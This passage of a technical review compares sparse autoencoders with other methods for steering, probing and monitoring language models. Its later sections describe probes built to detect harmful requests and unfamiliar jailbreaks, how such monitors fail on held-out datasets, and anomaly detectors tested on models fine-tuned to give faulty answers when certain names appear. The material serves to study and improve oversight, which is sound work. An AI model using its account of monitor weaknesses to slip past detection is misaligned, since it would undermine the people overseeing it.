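$$x \mapsto (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\mu_k .$$

To steer with SAEs, they added a multiple of the latent's direction, as is usual. The model continued the prompt "I think that", and GPT-4o-mini rated each continuation for fluency and for how well it expressed the concept. The final score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best steering strength. On Gemma, the mixture's median score was about twice that of the SAEs. On Llama, it was about a third higher, with weaker results at layer 8. Using more regions did not consistently improve the results.

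Stating the topic in the prompt did better than both the mixture and SAEs, as did ReFT-r1, a supervised method that learns a direction for each concept from labelled data. The mixture's advantage over SAEs came from expressing the concept more strongly, and its text was less fluent than theirs in most settings.

The form of the intervention matters, especially for the mixture. In a separate test on 100 units at layer 18 of Gemma, the mixture's average score was 0.24 when moving towards the centroid and 0.12 when adding it. The SAEs scored 0.177 when moving towards their directions and 0.195 when adding them. The mixture's result fits the earlier finding that steering works better when it keeps activations in their usual range, since a centroid lies among real activations. But moving halfway to a centroid also removes half of the original activation. The test does not show how this affects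 the meaning of a longer text, because "I think that" has little content to lose.

*Through the LENS* (2026) applied mixtures to LLaVA-1.5, a model that takes both images and text. The mixtures again steered the model better than either an SAE or the difference between the average activations with and without a concept, for every number of regions and coordinates tested.

### When concepts add up

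The mixture draws each activation from a single region, so it handles sums of concepts poorly, as SpaDE did. For texts that mention a day and a temperature, it could use seven regions, one per day, each with its own local coordinate for temperature. This would reconstruct the activations well, but no single part of the model would represent temperature in general.

Fel and colleagues demonstrated the problem on artificial data. They embedded 128 features in a 128-dimensional space, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes such as circles and helices, and made each activation by adding points from four of them. There are about 10.7 million ways to choose the four, far too many to give each its own region. For each feature, they selected the part of the model that best predicted its presence and measured how much of the feature's variance that part could reconstruct. A mixture scored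 0.38 and a TopK SAE 0.53, while a perfect method would score 0.99. Responsibilities cannot fix this, because they express uncertainty about which single region produced the activation, not the presence of several. When Fel and colleagues ignored the responsibilities and added contributions from several of the mixture's subspaces, the score rose to 0.88, so the subspaces were useful and the fault was in the rule for combining them.

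### Groups of latents that switch on together

*Block-sparse featurizers*, which Fel and colleagues propose for such data, keep the subspaces but allow several to be active at once. They divide the latents into $G$ groups of $b$ latents each. The encoder computes all $b$ values for every group, and the model keeps the $k$ groups with the largest values overall:

$$a_g = E_g x + c_g, \qquad \hat x = \sum_{g\,\in\,\text{top } k \text{ by } \lVert a_g\rVert} D_g\, a_g .$$

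With $b=1$ this is a TopK SAE, except that strengths may be negative. With $k=1$ it resembles the mixture without the centroids. The length $\lVert a_g\rVert$ indicates how strongly a concept is present, and the direction of $a_g$ indicates which version of the concept is present. A group of two latents can represent a whole circle around the origin, which takes four latents in an ordinary TopK SAE.

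Grouping also reduces the number of bits needed to specify which latents are active. If the 16,384 latents in the earlier example are divided into 4,096 groups of four, specifying eight active groups takes about 81 bits, while specifying the same number of latents (32) individually takes about 330. But grouping is less flexible, because the four latents in a group must switch on together.

Three versions of the model scored between 0.93 and 0.97 on the artificial data, partly because the data follow the assumption behind the models. The results on DINOv3, an image model, are more informative. Fel and colleagues counted the bits needed to describe its activations to a fixed accuracy, including the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. For a version that keeps the directions within a group perpendicular, groups of two to four latents gave the shortest descriptions at every dictionary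 size. For a version without that constraint, the best group size was between one and three, so grouping had a smaller advantage over single latents. When groups had up to 16 latents, their activity still filled only two to four dimensions on average.

InceptionV1, an older image model, has a family of neurons that respond to curves at different angles. Each neuron or SAE latent covers a narrow range of angles, but a single group of 16 latents responded to all of them, and the angle could be read from the group's values. SAEs failed to capture ages and years in Llama this compactly. However, Fel and colleagues doubt that their models suit language, and they tested them only on image models.

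Having groups does not guarantee one concept per group. Jerpelea and Ananthram (*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, 2026) repeated the artificial experiment with the perpendicular version and got an average score of 0.77, against 0.65 for an SAE whose latents they had grouped after training. When some features tended to occur together, the block-sparse model still scored 0.77, but the grouped SAE fell to 0.59. In the remaining failures, two groups split a single feature, each covering different dimensions of it, even when there were exactly as many groups as features. Stopping overlapping groups from being active together raised the share of well-recovered curved features from 0.77 to 0.90. In real image models, most features were still split over several groups.

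Labels can help gather a concept into one group. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) used outlines of objects in photographs to set each group's starting directions and guide training. Language models judged that 93% of pairs of a group's strongest responses shared a specific meaning, compared with 68% for a block-sparse model that used the labels in its training loss but not to set its starting directions. Some of the benefit extended to kinds of object left out of the guidance. However, the method needs labelled images, while SAEs and mixtures can find concepts that nobody thought to label.

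### Letting the number of latents vary

In all these models, the size of the code is fixed in advance by the number of coordinates per region or the number of active groups. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried to mix groups of one, two and three latents, but training did not match the groups to features of the right dimension. VAEase, introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), lets the number of active latents depend on the input. It modifies the *variational autoencoder*, whose encoder gives each latent a mean $m_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ and draws the latent's value $z_j$ at random from a distribution with that mean and standard deviation.

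The training loss penalises every latent whose distribution differs from a standard normal. A latent that the input does not need can avoid the penalty with $m_j = 0$ and $\sigma_j = 1$, which makes it pure noise. A latent that carries information has a $\sigma_j$ close to 0. In an ordinary variational autoencoder the decoder has to ignore noisy latents, and it usually does so by giving them zero weight for all inputs. The result is a low-dimensional model. VAEase instead multiplies each latent by a factor that depends on the input:

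$$\tilde z_j = (1-\sigma_j)\,z_j .$$

A latent with $\sigma_j = 1$ contributes nothing to this input but can still be used for other inputs, while one with $\sigma_j = 0.01$ passes almost unchanged.

Lu and colleagues prove a result about data on a union of manifolds, where each data point lies on one of several manifolds with dimensions $r_1, \dots, r_n$. If the model has at least $r_1+\dots+r_n$ latents, then as the decoder's noise goes to zero, the best solutions' reconstruction error also goes to zero, and they use exactly $r_i$ latents on almost all of manifold $i$. Training may not find these solutions. The theorem also requires that each manifold can be flattened smoothly onto ordinary $r_i$-dimensional space. A closed circle can't be flattened this way unless it is cut at a point. Each data point belongs to one manifold, just as each point in the mixture belongs to one region. Each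 combination of concepts can be treated as a separate manifold, but the number of latents the theorem requires then grows with the number of combinations.

On artificial data, VAEase came close to the theoretical result after training. For four curved manifolds with 5, 5, 10 and 10 dimensions, it used 5, 5, 11 and 11 latents. A TopK SAE used between 10 and 19 different latents on each, and an ordinary variational autoencoder used between 17 and 21. Lu and colleagues also trained the models on 2.1 million 512-dimensional activations from Pythia, a family of open language models. VAEase had a reconstruction error of 39.5 with an average of 22.5 active latents, compared with 45.1 and 30 for the TopK SAE. VAEase's inactive latents are close to zero but not exactly zero, so the count depends on a threshold, which Lu and colleagues set by the same rule in all their experiments. They did not examine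 what the latents respond to, so it is unknown whether these shorter codes are easier to interpret.

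## Recognising harmful requests in unfamiliar prompts

A description of activations can reconstruct them well and have readable parts without being useful for any other task. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported training probes to recognise requests for harmful help, then testing them on kinds of prompt that were absent from training. Probes on the raw activations did better than probes on SAE latents on these unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected the latents to help most. The team then made SAE research a lower priority.

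### New jailbreaks

A *jailbreak* is wording designed to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The probes had to judge what the user wanted, so a harmful request kept its label even if a jailbreak worked. The researchers also wrapped harmful texts in harmless tasks, such as counting the words, so that a probe could not succeed just by spotting alarming vocabulary. The unfamiliar prompts differed from the familiar ones in several ways:

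| | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), a set of prompts that models often refuse by mistake, internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Three role-playing prompts and a string of characters found by automated search | Two other published jailbreaks |
| Harmless tasks | Count the words; ignore one item in a list | Repeat in capitals; find synonyms |
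| Number | 4,046 for training, 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

The activations came from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Taking each coordinate's maximum over the prompt's tokens gave similar results to using the activation at the token that ends the user's turn.

A *linear probe* computes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates and classifies the prompt as harmful if the sum exceeds a threshold. The team compared it with probes on a single SAE latent and on $k$ latents, with $k$ between 2 and 50. In one method, they selected the $k$ latents whose average strength differed most between harmful and harmless training prompts. Training on the labels can give a linear probe any direction, whereas an SAE probe can use only the latents that the SAE has already learned.

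The linear probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single latent could fit the training data. Probes using five latents closed most of the gap with the linear probe, and those using about twenty scored almost perfectly on familiar prompts. On unfamiliar prompts, the probes using latents lost more accuracy than the linear probe did, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

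The SAEs may have done worse than the linear probe because they were trained on the chat model's activations on general text, not on conversations. Smith and colleagues therefore trained new SAEs on conversations and, separately, continued training the old ones on conversations. Each approach closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Adding the probes' training prompts to the SAEs' training data made no significant difference.

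All this concerns out-of-distribution classification with labels, not the detection of new jailbreaks. The study compared the SAE with the full 3,584-dimensional activation, not with a low-dimensional model.

### Why the SAE probes fell short

Smith and colleagues distinguish noise in the training set, spurious correlations that hold only in the original kind of data, and the true signal. Noise cannot explain the result, because both kinds of probe did almost perfectly on familiar prompts they had not seen. The SAE probes must have relied more on spurious correlations. The team had expected the reverse, on the assumption that harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and that each has its own latent or small group of latents. They offer four explanations of what went wrong:

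- Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help a sparse probe.
- The SAE may represent the right concepts, but not cleanly.
- Some of the necessary directions may be missing from the dictionary.
- Spurious patterns may have latents of their own, so that a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the true signal.

The best evidence concerns directions missing from the SAE's reconstructions $\hat x$. The team trained linear probes on these reconstructions instead of on the SAE's latents. On familiar test prompts, the probes scored 0.002 below probes trained on the original activations. On unfamiliar prompts, the gap was 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the SAEs adapted to chat. If these are differences in AUROC, the share of harmful–harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from about one in a thousand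 to about one in twenty.

A limit on the number of latents cannot explain this loss, because a linear probe with weights $a$ uses every active latent:

$$a^\top\hat{x} = a^\top b + \sum_{i\,:\,z_i>0} z_i\,(a^\top v_i).$$

Some of the information that the probe needs on unfamiliar prompts must therefore be in the SAE's error. The loss could come from missing directions or from inaccurate strengths, and the test does not fully separate the two. The improvement from chat data suggests that an SAE can learn some of the missing structure.

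The team tested the explanation about spurious patterns only indirectly. In an early version of the data, a latent that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because Alpaca contained questions and HarmBench contained only instructions. The team removed such differences in format before the final comparison. This also kept the linear probe from learning them, so the final scores somewhat understate what the SAEs contributed. The team did not test whether harmful intent is a simple function of the model's concepts, and guesses that several of the explanations are partly right.

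Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, not how good the SAEs are. He argued that even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly, a probe restricted to a few latents might not generalise better than a dense one. He would consider it a fairer test of interpretability if a person read the latents and chose which ones the probe could use. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a close second would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap implies the SAEs failed to find the right concepts.

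Marks's objection applies to the probes with few latents, but it does not explain the loss in the reconstructions, a loss that a perfect decomposition would not have.

### Adding SAE probes to 113 tasks

Harmful intent might simply be a bad task for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a headline ran on the front page, and whether one sentence follows from another. They used the activations at each text's last token in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods on raw activations: logistic regression (a linear probe), the same regression on up to 100 principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and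 small neural networks.

With so many methods, some SAE probe is bound to score best on some tasks by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved results. For each task, they chose the method with the best score on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks. Including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC.

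The researchers had not expected SAEs to help much in such easy conditions, where a dense probe has enough data to find a good direction. They expected more benefit when data were poor, because a small set of meaningful latents might keep a probe from fitting accidental patterns. To test this, they reduced the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. Flipped labels made validation scores unreliable, so in that test they compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions, and the results were similar on Llama 3.1 8B.

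In one variant, the SAE probes' success rate depended heavily on the baselines. When the SAE probes could use each latent's maximum over the whole text, they beat the last-token methods on 19.6% of a sample of 60 tasks, up from 2.2%. But only the SAE probes had access to the earlier tokens. After the researchers added a baseline probe on raw activations that learns which tokens to attend to, the share fell to 8.7%.

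The unfamiliar data came from altering the test texts of eight tasks, for example by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression again did better overall than an SAE probe. In a task to recognise the phrase "living room", a latent whose description mentioned living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 after translation into French, where it did not respond to the phrase at all. The description was correct for English but did not include the fact that the latent was specific to English.

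The researchers also tested the explanation about spurious patterns more directly. On three of the shifted tasks, a language model read the descriptions of the eight most useful latents and ranked them by relevance, and the researchers dropped the least relevant. This is close to the test that Marks considers fair. This pruning raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks and did not help on the third. The gains were small compared with the drop from familiar to unfamiliar data, so spurious latents were not the main problem. The descriptions also did not reliably show which latents would transfer. In the "living room" task, the latent that did best in French had a description about laboratory equipment, and the language model had ranked it last.

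This study included PCA among its five ordinary methods, but its test on unfamiliar data compared only an SAE probe with logistic regression on full activations. So these 113 tasks also do not show whether a sparse or a low-dimensional code generalises better.

### When raw activations also generalise badly

Linear probes on raw activations do not always handle unfamiliar prompts as well as the one that scored 0.999 in the DeepMind study. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, trained probes to recognise whether a question can be answered from the text that comes with it. On familiar kinds of question, the linear probe was right about 90% of the time and the best single latent about 80%. On other kinds, such as equations with an unknown variable or questions about celebrities, the accuracy of both varied widely, and neither was consistently better.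 Some latents worked well on these unfamiliar questions, but they were not the ones selected using the training data. Combining several latents improved the scores on familiar questions but did not beat the best single latent on unfamiliar ones.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested how well probes recognise malicious prompts from datasets they were not trained on. The benchmark combines 18 datasets of jailbreaks, harmful requests, instructions hidden in documents and harmless prompts, with 105,000 prompts in all. When each dataset contributed to both training and test data, a linear probe on raw activations from Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time, the AUROC fell to 0.912, and an SAE probe scored 0.838. The SAE came from layer 27 and the raw activations from layer 31, but this probably explains little of the gap, because raw activations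 from layer 27 did about as well.

Many of these datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe can succeed by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified the dataset correctly 96.6% of the time using SAE latents and 89% of the time using raw activations, so the sparse code made these irrelevant differences easier to detect. Depending on the model, between 28% and 44% of the most important latents lost or reversed their predictive value when one dataset was left out of training. This supports the DeepMind team's suggestion that spurious patterns have their own latents.

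It also qualifies the DeepMind result, in which the harmful and harmless training prompts likewise came from two separate datasets. The team removed the format differences it had found, and its probe then passed one demanding test. When Fomin trained a linear probe on the other datasets and tested it on HarmBench, the source of the DeepMind team's harmful training prompts, it classified only 43% of the HarmBench prompts correctly.

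### New combinations of familiar concepts

Superposition is a reason to expect linear probes to fail on some unfamiliar inputs. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies new combinations of concepts that all appeared in training. The three colour directions, 120 degrees apart in a plane, can serve as an example. Each colour that is present has a strength between 0 and 1, and the task is to tell whether red is above 0.5. In training, red and blue each appear only with green.

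A linear probe can be perfect on these pairs only if it ignores green, so its direction must be perpendicular to green. Along that direction, red at strength $r$ contributes $0.87r$ and blue at strength $s$ contributes $-0.87s$. The threshold is 0.43, the contribution of red at half strength. In training this works, because blue never occurs with red. When the two do occur together, the probe's score is

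$$0.87\,(r-s),$$

which exceeds the threshold only if red is stronger than blue by more than 0.5. If the strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe misses three quarters of the cases in which red is above 0.5. A decoder that knows the three directions makes no mistakes, since at most two colours are present.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran larger versions of this experiment with up to 10,000 artificial concepts. When given the true directions, a search for the best sparse code of each input was about 97% accurate on new combinations at every size. When the method had to learn the directions from data, it reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for linear probes, but fell behind them with more concepts. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size. Replacing the SAE's encoder with the slower search did not help, because the SAE's dictionary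 had the wrong directions.

In this setting, sparse codes can in principle generalise better than linear probes, but SAEs don't, because they learn poor dictionaries. Whether this applies to harmful requests is less clear. The DeepMind team's linear probe performed almost as well on new jailbreaks, so the kind of interference in the colour example can't have been a serious problem there.

The evidence from real language models covers only familiar data. On eight text classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, the slower method with its own learned dictionary averaged 95.8%, compared with 95.6% for raw activations and 94.6% for a TopK SAE. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark of natural text that holds out combinations of known concepts.

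### Cases in which SAE features did better

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) reports that SAEs helped probes work on unfamiliar text. The interpretability company Goodfire built probes for Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent. Goodfire trained the probes on synthetic messages to protect users' privacy, but the probes had to work on real ones. Probes on the latents of an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B found more of the personal information in real messages than probes on raw activations did, and Rakuten put the SAE probes into use.

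Goodfire has a commercial interest in this result, but there are also technical reasons why it might differ from the others. The task was to label individual tokens, not whole prompts, and many messages were in Japanese. With English data alone, SAE probes had no advantage even on the synthetic messages. The main classifiers were built from decision trees, which split the data on one coordinate at a time. This suits latents better than raw activations, because a single latent often corresponds to something specific. That can't be the whole explanation, since probes that combine all the raw coordinates with learned attention came closer to the SAE probes but still generalised less well. A smaller language model that Goodfire trained directly on the task matched the SAE probes on one measure and beat them on another.

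The other positive result is for images. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) report that SAE features improve OOD generalisation. They trained classifiers to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, an image collection, using either an image model's final activation or the latents of an SAE trained on such activations. They then tested the classifiers on four unfamiliar sets: new photographs, pencil sketches, photographs selected to be difficult, and artworks. The table gives the accuracy in percent without and with the SAE, and the last column gives the unweighted average over the four sets.

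| Image model | Familiar | New photographs | Sketches | Difficult photographs | Artworks | Average, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.2 → 83.8 | 75.0 → 75.5 | 62.2 → 63.4 | 58.2 → 61.8 | 75.2 → 66.3 | 67.6 → 66.7 |
| CLIP | 79.7 → 81.9 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 53.5 → 53.8 | 42.1 → 39.6 | 57.5 → 55.8 | 55.8 → 55.4 |
| ResNet | 80.1 → 78.3 | 68.6 → 66.4 | 28.8 → 25.4 | 5.0 → 2.6 | 27.3 → 23.2 | 32.4 → 29.4 |

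These numbers do not support the general claim. The SAE raised accuracy in five of the twelve unfamiliar comparisons and lowered it in seven, and average accuracy fell for all three image models. Some of the gains also have little to do with generalisation. With CLIP, accuracy rose by about two points on both familiar and new photographs, as one would expect if the SAE simply made the classes easier to learn. The SAE's best result was a gain of 3.6 points on difficult photographs with DINOv2, but the same SAE lowered accuracy on artworks by 8.8 points.

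The remaining gains don't contradict the language results, because the experiments differ in several ways. The image classifiers could use every latent, which for DINOv2 meant 12,288 inputs instead of 1,536, whereas the language probes mostly used a few selected latents. The image SAEs were trained on the same collection of photographs as the classifiers, while the language SAEs were trained on general text. Kantamneni and colleagues also tuned their baselines for each task, whereas Olson and colleagues used the same training settings throughout and acknowledge that tuning might raise the scores of classifiers without an SAE. The extra inputs alone don't explain the gains, however, because SAEs trained without a sparsity penalty performed about as well as the original activations.

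### Finding concepts nobody has named

All of these tests start with a concept that someone has chosen and labelled. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are best at finding concepts nobody thought to look for, which such tests don't measure. A probe for harmful intent requires the concept in advance, whereas a researcher who wants to know what makes people click on headlines is trying to find the concept. An SAE trained on headlines provides candidate concepts, and the researcher can check which latents predict clicks and read their descriptions. One might be surprise, a familiar concept whose relevance was unknown. A researcher could also ask which concepts a language model represents after it has written the first line of a poem.

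Peng and colleagues explain the negative results by pointing out that a reconstruction contains less information about an input than the original activation. This explains why SAE probes don't perform best on familiar data, but not why they generalise poorly, because losing information can help if the lost information is misleading.

The question marks in the DeepMind team's data are a small example of such a discovery, and Kantamneni and colleagues made similar ones. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, a latent that responds to punctuation led them to notice that the AI's texts more often ended in a full stop. In a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, another latent's answers repeatedly differed from the labels and were often correct. A majority vote of three language models found 25% of a sample of the labels to be wrong. On the mislabelled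 sentences, this latent was correct more often than a linear probe trained on the faulty labels.

They could also make both discoveries without an SAE, by looking at the texts to which an ordinary linear probe responded most strongly. Marks mentions a similar case, in which searching a model's training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs for finding out what was wrong with the model. However, in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that using the SAE was considerably easier in practice because tools for browsing latents already existed. They also doubt that the linear probe would have revealed a spurious pattern that was only the second or third most important, because a probe gives a single direction while an SAE gives many separate ones.

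The ability to discover concepts is thus a reason to prefer SAEs over methods that need a concept specified in advance. PCA and mixtures of factor analyzers do not need one either, so this does not establish whether a sparse dictionary finds more than they do.

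## Anomalous answers from language models

An anomaly detector learns only from normal activations, unlike a probe for harmful intent, which is trained on labelled examples of harmful requests. Interpretability researchers have argued about whether an SAE should detect anomalies better than a narrow autoencoder, whose code has fewer entries than the activation and no sparsity constraint.

The objection to SAEs is that a dictionary has directions only for things that occur in its training data, so no latent represents an anomaly that was absent from that data. The usual reply is that the SAE will reconstruct the anomalous activation badly, so the reconstruction error should still expose the anomaly. But a detector that uses only this error treats the sparse code as nothing more than a bottleneck, so it is unclear what sparsity adds. A narrow autoencoder also has a bottleneck and is easier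 to train.

The two bottlenecks do discard different things, though, so which error is the better alarm depends on the anomaly.

Two proposals use the sparse code itself to detect anomalies. The first is to train the SAE on both trusted data, which contains no anomalies, and untrusted data, which may contain some, so that the dictionary can include directions for the anomalies. A latent that fires on a new input but never fired on the trusted data is then a warning. The second is to flag inputs on which familiar latents fire in rare combinations, which works even if the SAE was trained only on normal data.

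### Three anomalies and a plane

The three-vector example shows how these ideas differ. We give $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ a third coordinate of zero, so the familiar activations are still three unit vectors, 120 degrees apart, in one plane of three-dimensional space. PCA with two components reconstructs them exactly, and so does an SAE with three directions and one active latent. We then add three unfamiliar activations: a familiar vector at three times its length, the sum of two familiar vectors, and a unit vector $u = (0,0,1)$ perpendicular to the plane.

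| Activation | Squared error, PCA | Squared error, SAE | Squared Mahalanobis distance in the plane | Squared distance to the nearest familiar activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ (familiar) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| $3w_1$ | 0 | 0 | 18 | 4 |
| $w_1+w_2$ | 0 | 0.75 | 2 | 1 |
| $u$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The covariance in the plane is $\tfrac12 I$, so the squared Mahalanobis distance is twice the squared length of the activation's projection onto the plane. Tripling a unit vector in the plane raises the squared distance from 2 to 18. Neither model's error changes, since both can scale a direction freely. In the sparse code, the anomaly appears as a strength of 3 instead of 1.

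The SAE is better than PCA at detecting the sum $w_1+w_2$ as an anomaly. The sum lies in the plane and has length 1, so PCA reconstructs it perfectly and its Mahalanobis distance equals that of every familiar activation. If the SAE uses a single latent, as before, its error is 0.75. If it uses two, its error is also zero, and the only sign of the anomaly is that both latents are active together, which never happens for familiar activations.

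Both models reconstruct $u$ with an error of 1. The Mahalanobis distance of $u$ in the plane is 0, lower than for any familiar activation. Using the full covariance would help, but it has no inverse because the familiar data do not vary along the third axis. The standard remedy is to add a small number to every variance. Adding 0.01 gives $u$ a squared distance of 100 and the familiar vectors a squared distance of 1.96, so the full Mahalanobis distance can replace the reconstruction error. Counting unseen latents would catch $u$ only if the dictionary was trained on broader data and had a direction close to $u$. It would miss the other two anomalies either way.

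The last column of the table separates all three anomalies from the familiar activations without a sparse code. PCA and the Mahalanobis distance miss the sum because they use only the mean and covariance. A method that records where the familiar activations lie does not have this weakness. This is easy with three familiar points, but real activations mix many features. If each text activates dozens of latents, almost every ordinary text activates a set that has never occurred before. A detector then has to distinguish improbable combinations from merely new ones, which is more practical for pairs of latents than for whole sets.

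### Alice and Bob

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested several of these scores on language models for *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which means flagging an answer because the network produced it in an unusual way, whether or not the answer looks wrong. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb if it contained the name Bob. The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer. The questions covered five kinds of arithmetic and subjects such as the populations of cities, the sentiment of a text, and whether one sentence follows from another.

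With only two names, a detector could succeed by detecting that Alice's name was missing from a prompt. Johnston and colleagues therefore paired 16 names with correct answers and 16 with answers from the faulty rule. On Mistral, the extra names made detection harder or no easier for every kind of question except modular addition.

They fitted the detectors to a *trusted set* of questions from the easiest quarter, with four of the Alice-like names. The *test set* contained questions from the hardest quarter, with the other twelve names of each type. Even the normal test prompts therefore had harder questions and new names, so a detector that flagged everything unfamiliar would flag Alice and Bob alike. To get a high AUROC, a detector had to score Bob's answers as more unusual than Alice's.

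The detectors received no examples of Bob. They used the following scores, among others:

- **Mahalanobis distance** from the mean of the trusted activations.
- **Local outlier factor**, which compares how densely the trusted activations surround the new activation with how densely they surround its nearest neighbours. It does not assume that normal activations form a single cluster.
- **Unseen latents**, the number of SAE latents that are active on the new input and were never active on the trusted set.
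- **Diagonal Mahalanobis distance** on SAE latents, $\sum_i (z_i-\bar z_i)^2/s_i^2$, where $\bar z_i$ and $s_i^2$ are the mean and variance of latent $i$ on the trusted set. This treats the latents as independent.
- **Normalising flow** scores. A normalising flow is an invertible network that reshapes activations into a simple distribution. Johnston and colleagues scored its output either by the density of that distribution or by Mahalanobis distance.

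### Results by kind of question

On Llama, the average AUROC was 0.762 for local outlier factor, 0.741 for Mahalanobis distance on activations and 0.737 for unseen latents. These averages conceal a sharp divide. The table splits them using the paper's results for individual kinds of question, with scores combined across layers:

| Score | All ten kinds | Arithmetic (five kinds) | Other questions (five kinds) |
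|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 0.762 | 0.967 | 0.556 |
| Mahalanobis, activations | 0.741 | 0.993 | 0.489 |
| Unseen latents | 0.737 | 0.997 | 0.477 |
| Mahalanobis, flow output | 0.737 | 0.993 | 0.480 |
| Diagonal Mahalanobis, latents | 0.729 | 0.997 | 0.460 |
| Density, flow output | 0.581 | 0.659 | 0.503 |

Apart from the flow's density, every score was close to perfect on arithmetic and close to guessing on everything else.

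Some of the failures were inevitable because there was no anomaly to find. On three of the other five kinds, Llama had not learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on the test questions. Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded such cases, but the published averages match the mean over all ten kinds. Without those three, Mahalanobis distance averages 0.857, unseen latents 0.846 and local outlier factor 0.843. Local outlier factor loses its small lead, and the sparse and dense scores are practically equal.

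Llama did behave differently on the two remaining non-arithmetic kinds of question, populations and sentiment. For populations, the correct answer was always "true" on the easy questions and always "false" on Alice's test questions, so normal answers looked unusual for an irrelevant reason. Sentiment had no comparable flaw, and there the two SAE scores reached 0.45 and 0.43 and Mahalanobis distance reached 0.54. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* concludes that a model can develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods do not reliably detect. The group gave this work a lower priority.

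The team also tried scores that depend on how the network uses its activations. For example, some estimate how much changing each attention head (a part of the network that moves information between tokens) would affect a probe that predicts the model's answers. One such score reached 0.741 on sentiment, where scores based on activations alone had failed. But EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that no score of this type consistently beat simpler ones that use only activations.

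### What the agreement between detectors means

Across question types and layers, the AUROCs of unseen latents and Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.99. Johnston and colleagues suggest that most activation-based detectors draw the same distinctions. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the AUROCs of any two detectors that score near 1 on arithmetic and near 0.5 elsewhere will correlate strongly, even if the detectors flag different answers within each question type. Comparing their scores answer by answer would show whether they draw the same distinctions.

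A better reason to think that the detectors depend on the same thing comes from the activations. For each layer, EleutherAI calculated

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}}\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)},$$

where $\mu_{\text{Alice}}$ and $\mu_{\text{Bob}}$ are the average test activations for the two types of name and $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of all the test activations. No detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama's activations separated the two types less than Mistral's did. If two ways of answering leave the activations almost unchanged on average, describing those activations differently seems to help little.

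The experiment tests only part of the case for sparse codes. The SAEs were trained on the base version of Llama, before fine-tuning, and covered only layers 23 and 29, while the raw activations came from more layers. If fine-tuning created a new direction for Bob's way of answering, those SAEs may have no latent for it. Johnston and colleagues did not use the SAEs' reconstruction error as a score. They also did not test for unusual combinations of latents, since the diagonal distance is designed to ignore which latents fire together, and they did not compare the SAEs with a narrow autoencoder.

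Access to untrusted data made more difference than the choice between sparse and dense methods. Another score, quantum entropy, rescales activations by the covariance of the trusted set and then identifies directions in which the unlabelled test data vary unusually much. It averaged 0.791 on Llama and 0.936 on Mistral, compared with 0.741 and 0.816 for Mahalanobis distance. On sentiment with Llama, it reached 0.789. This score is a dense counterpart of the proposal to train an SAE on trusted and untrusted data together, which Johnston and colleagues did not try.

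### Following latents from layer to layer

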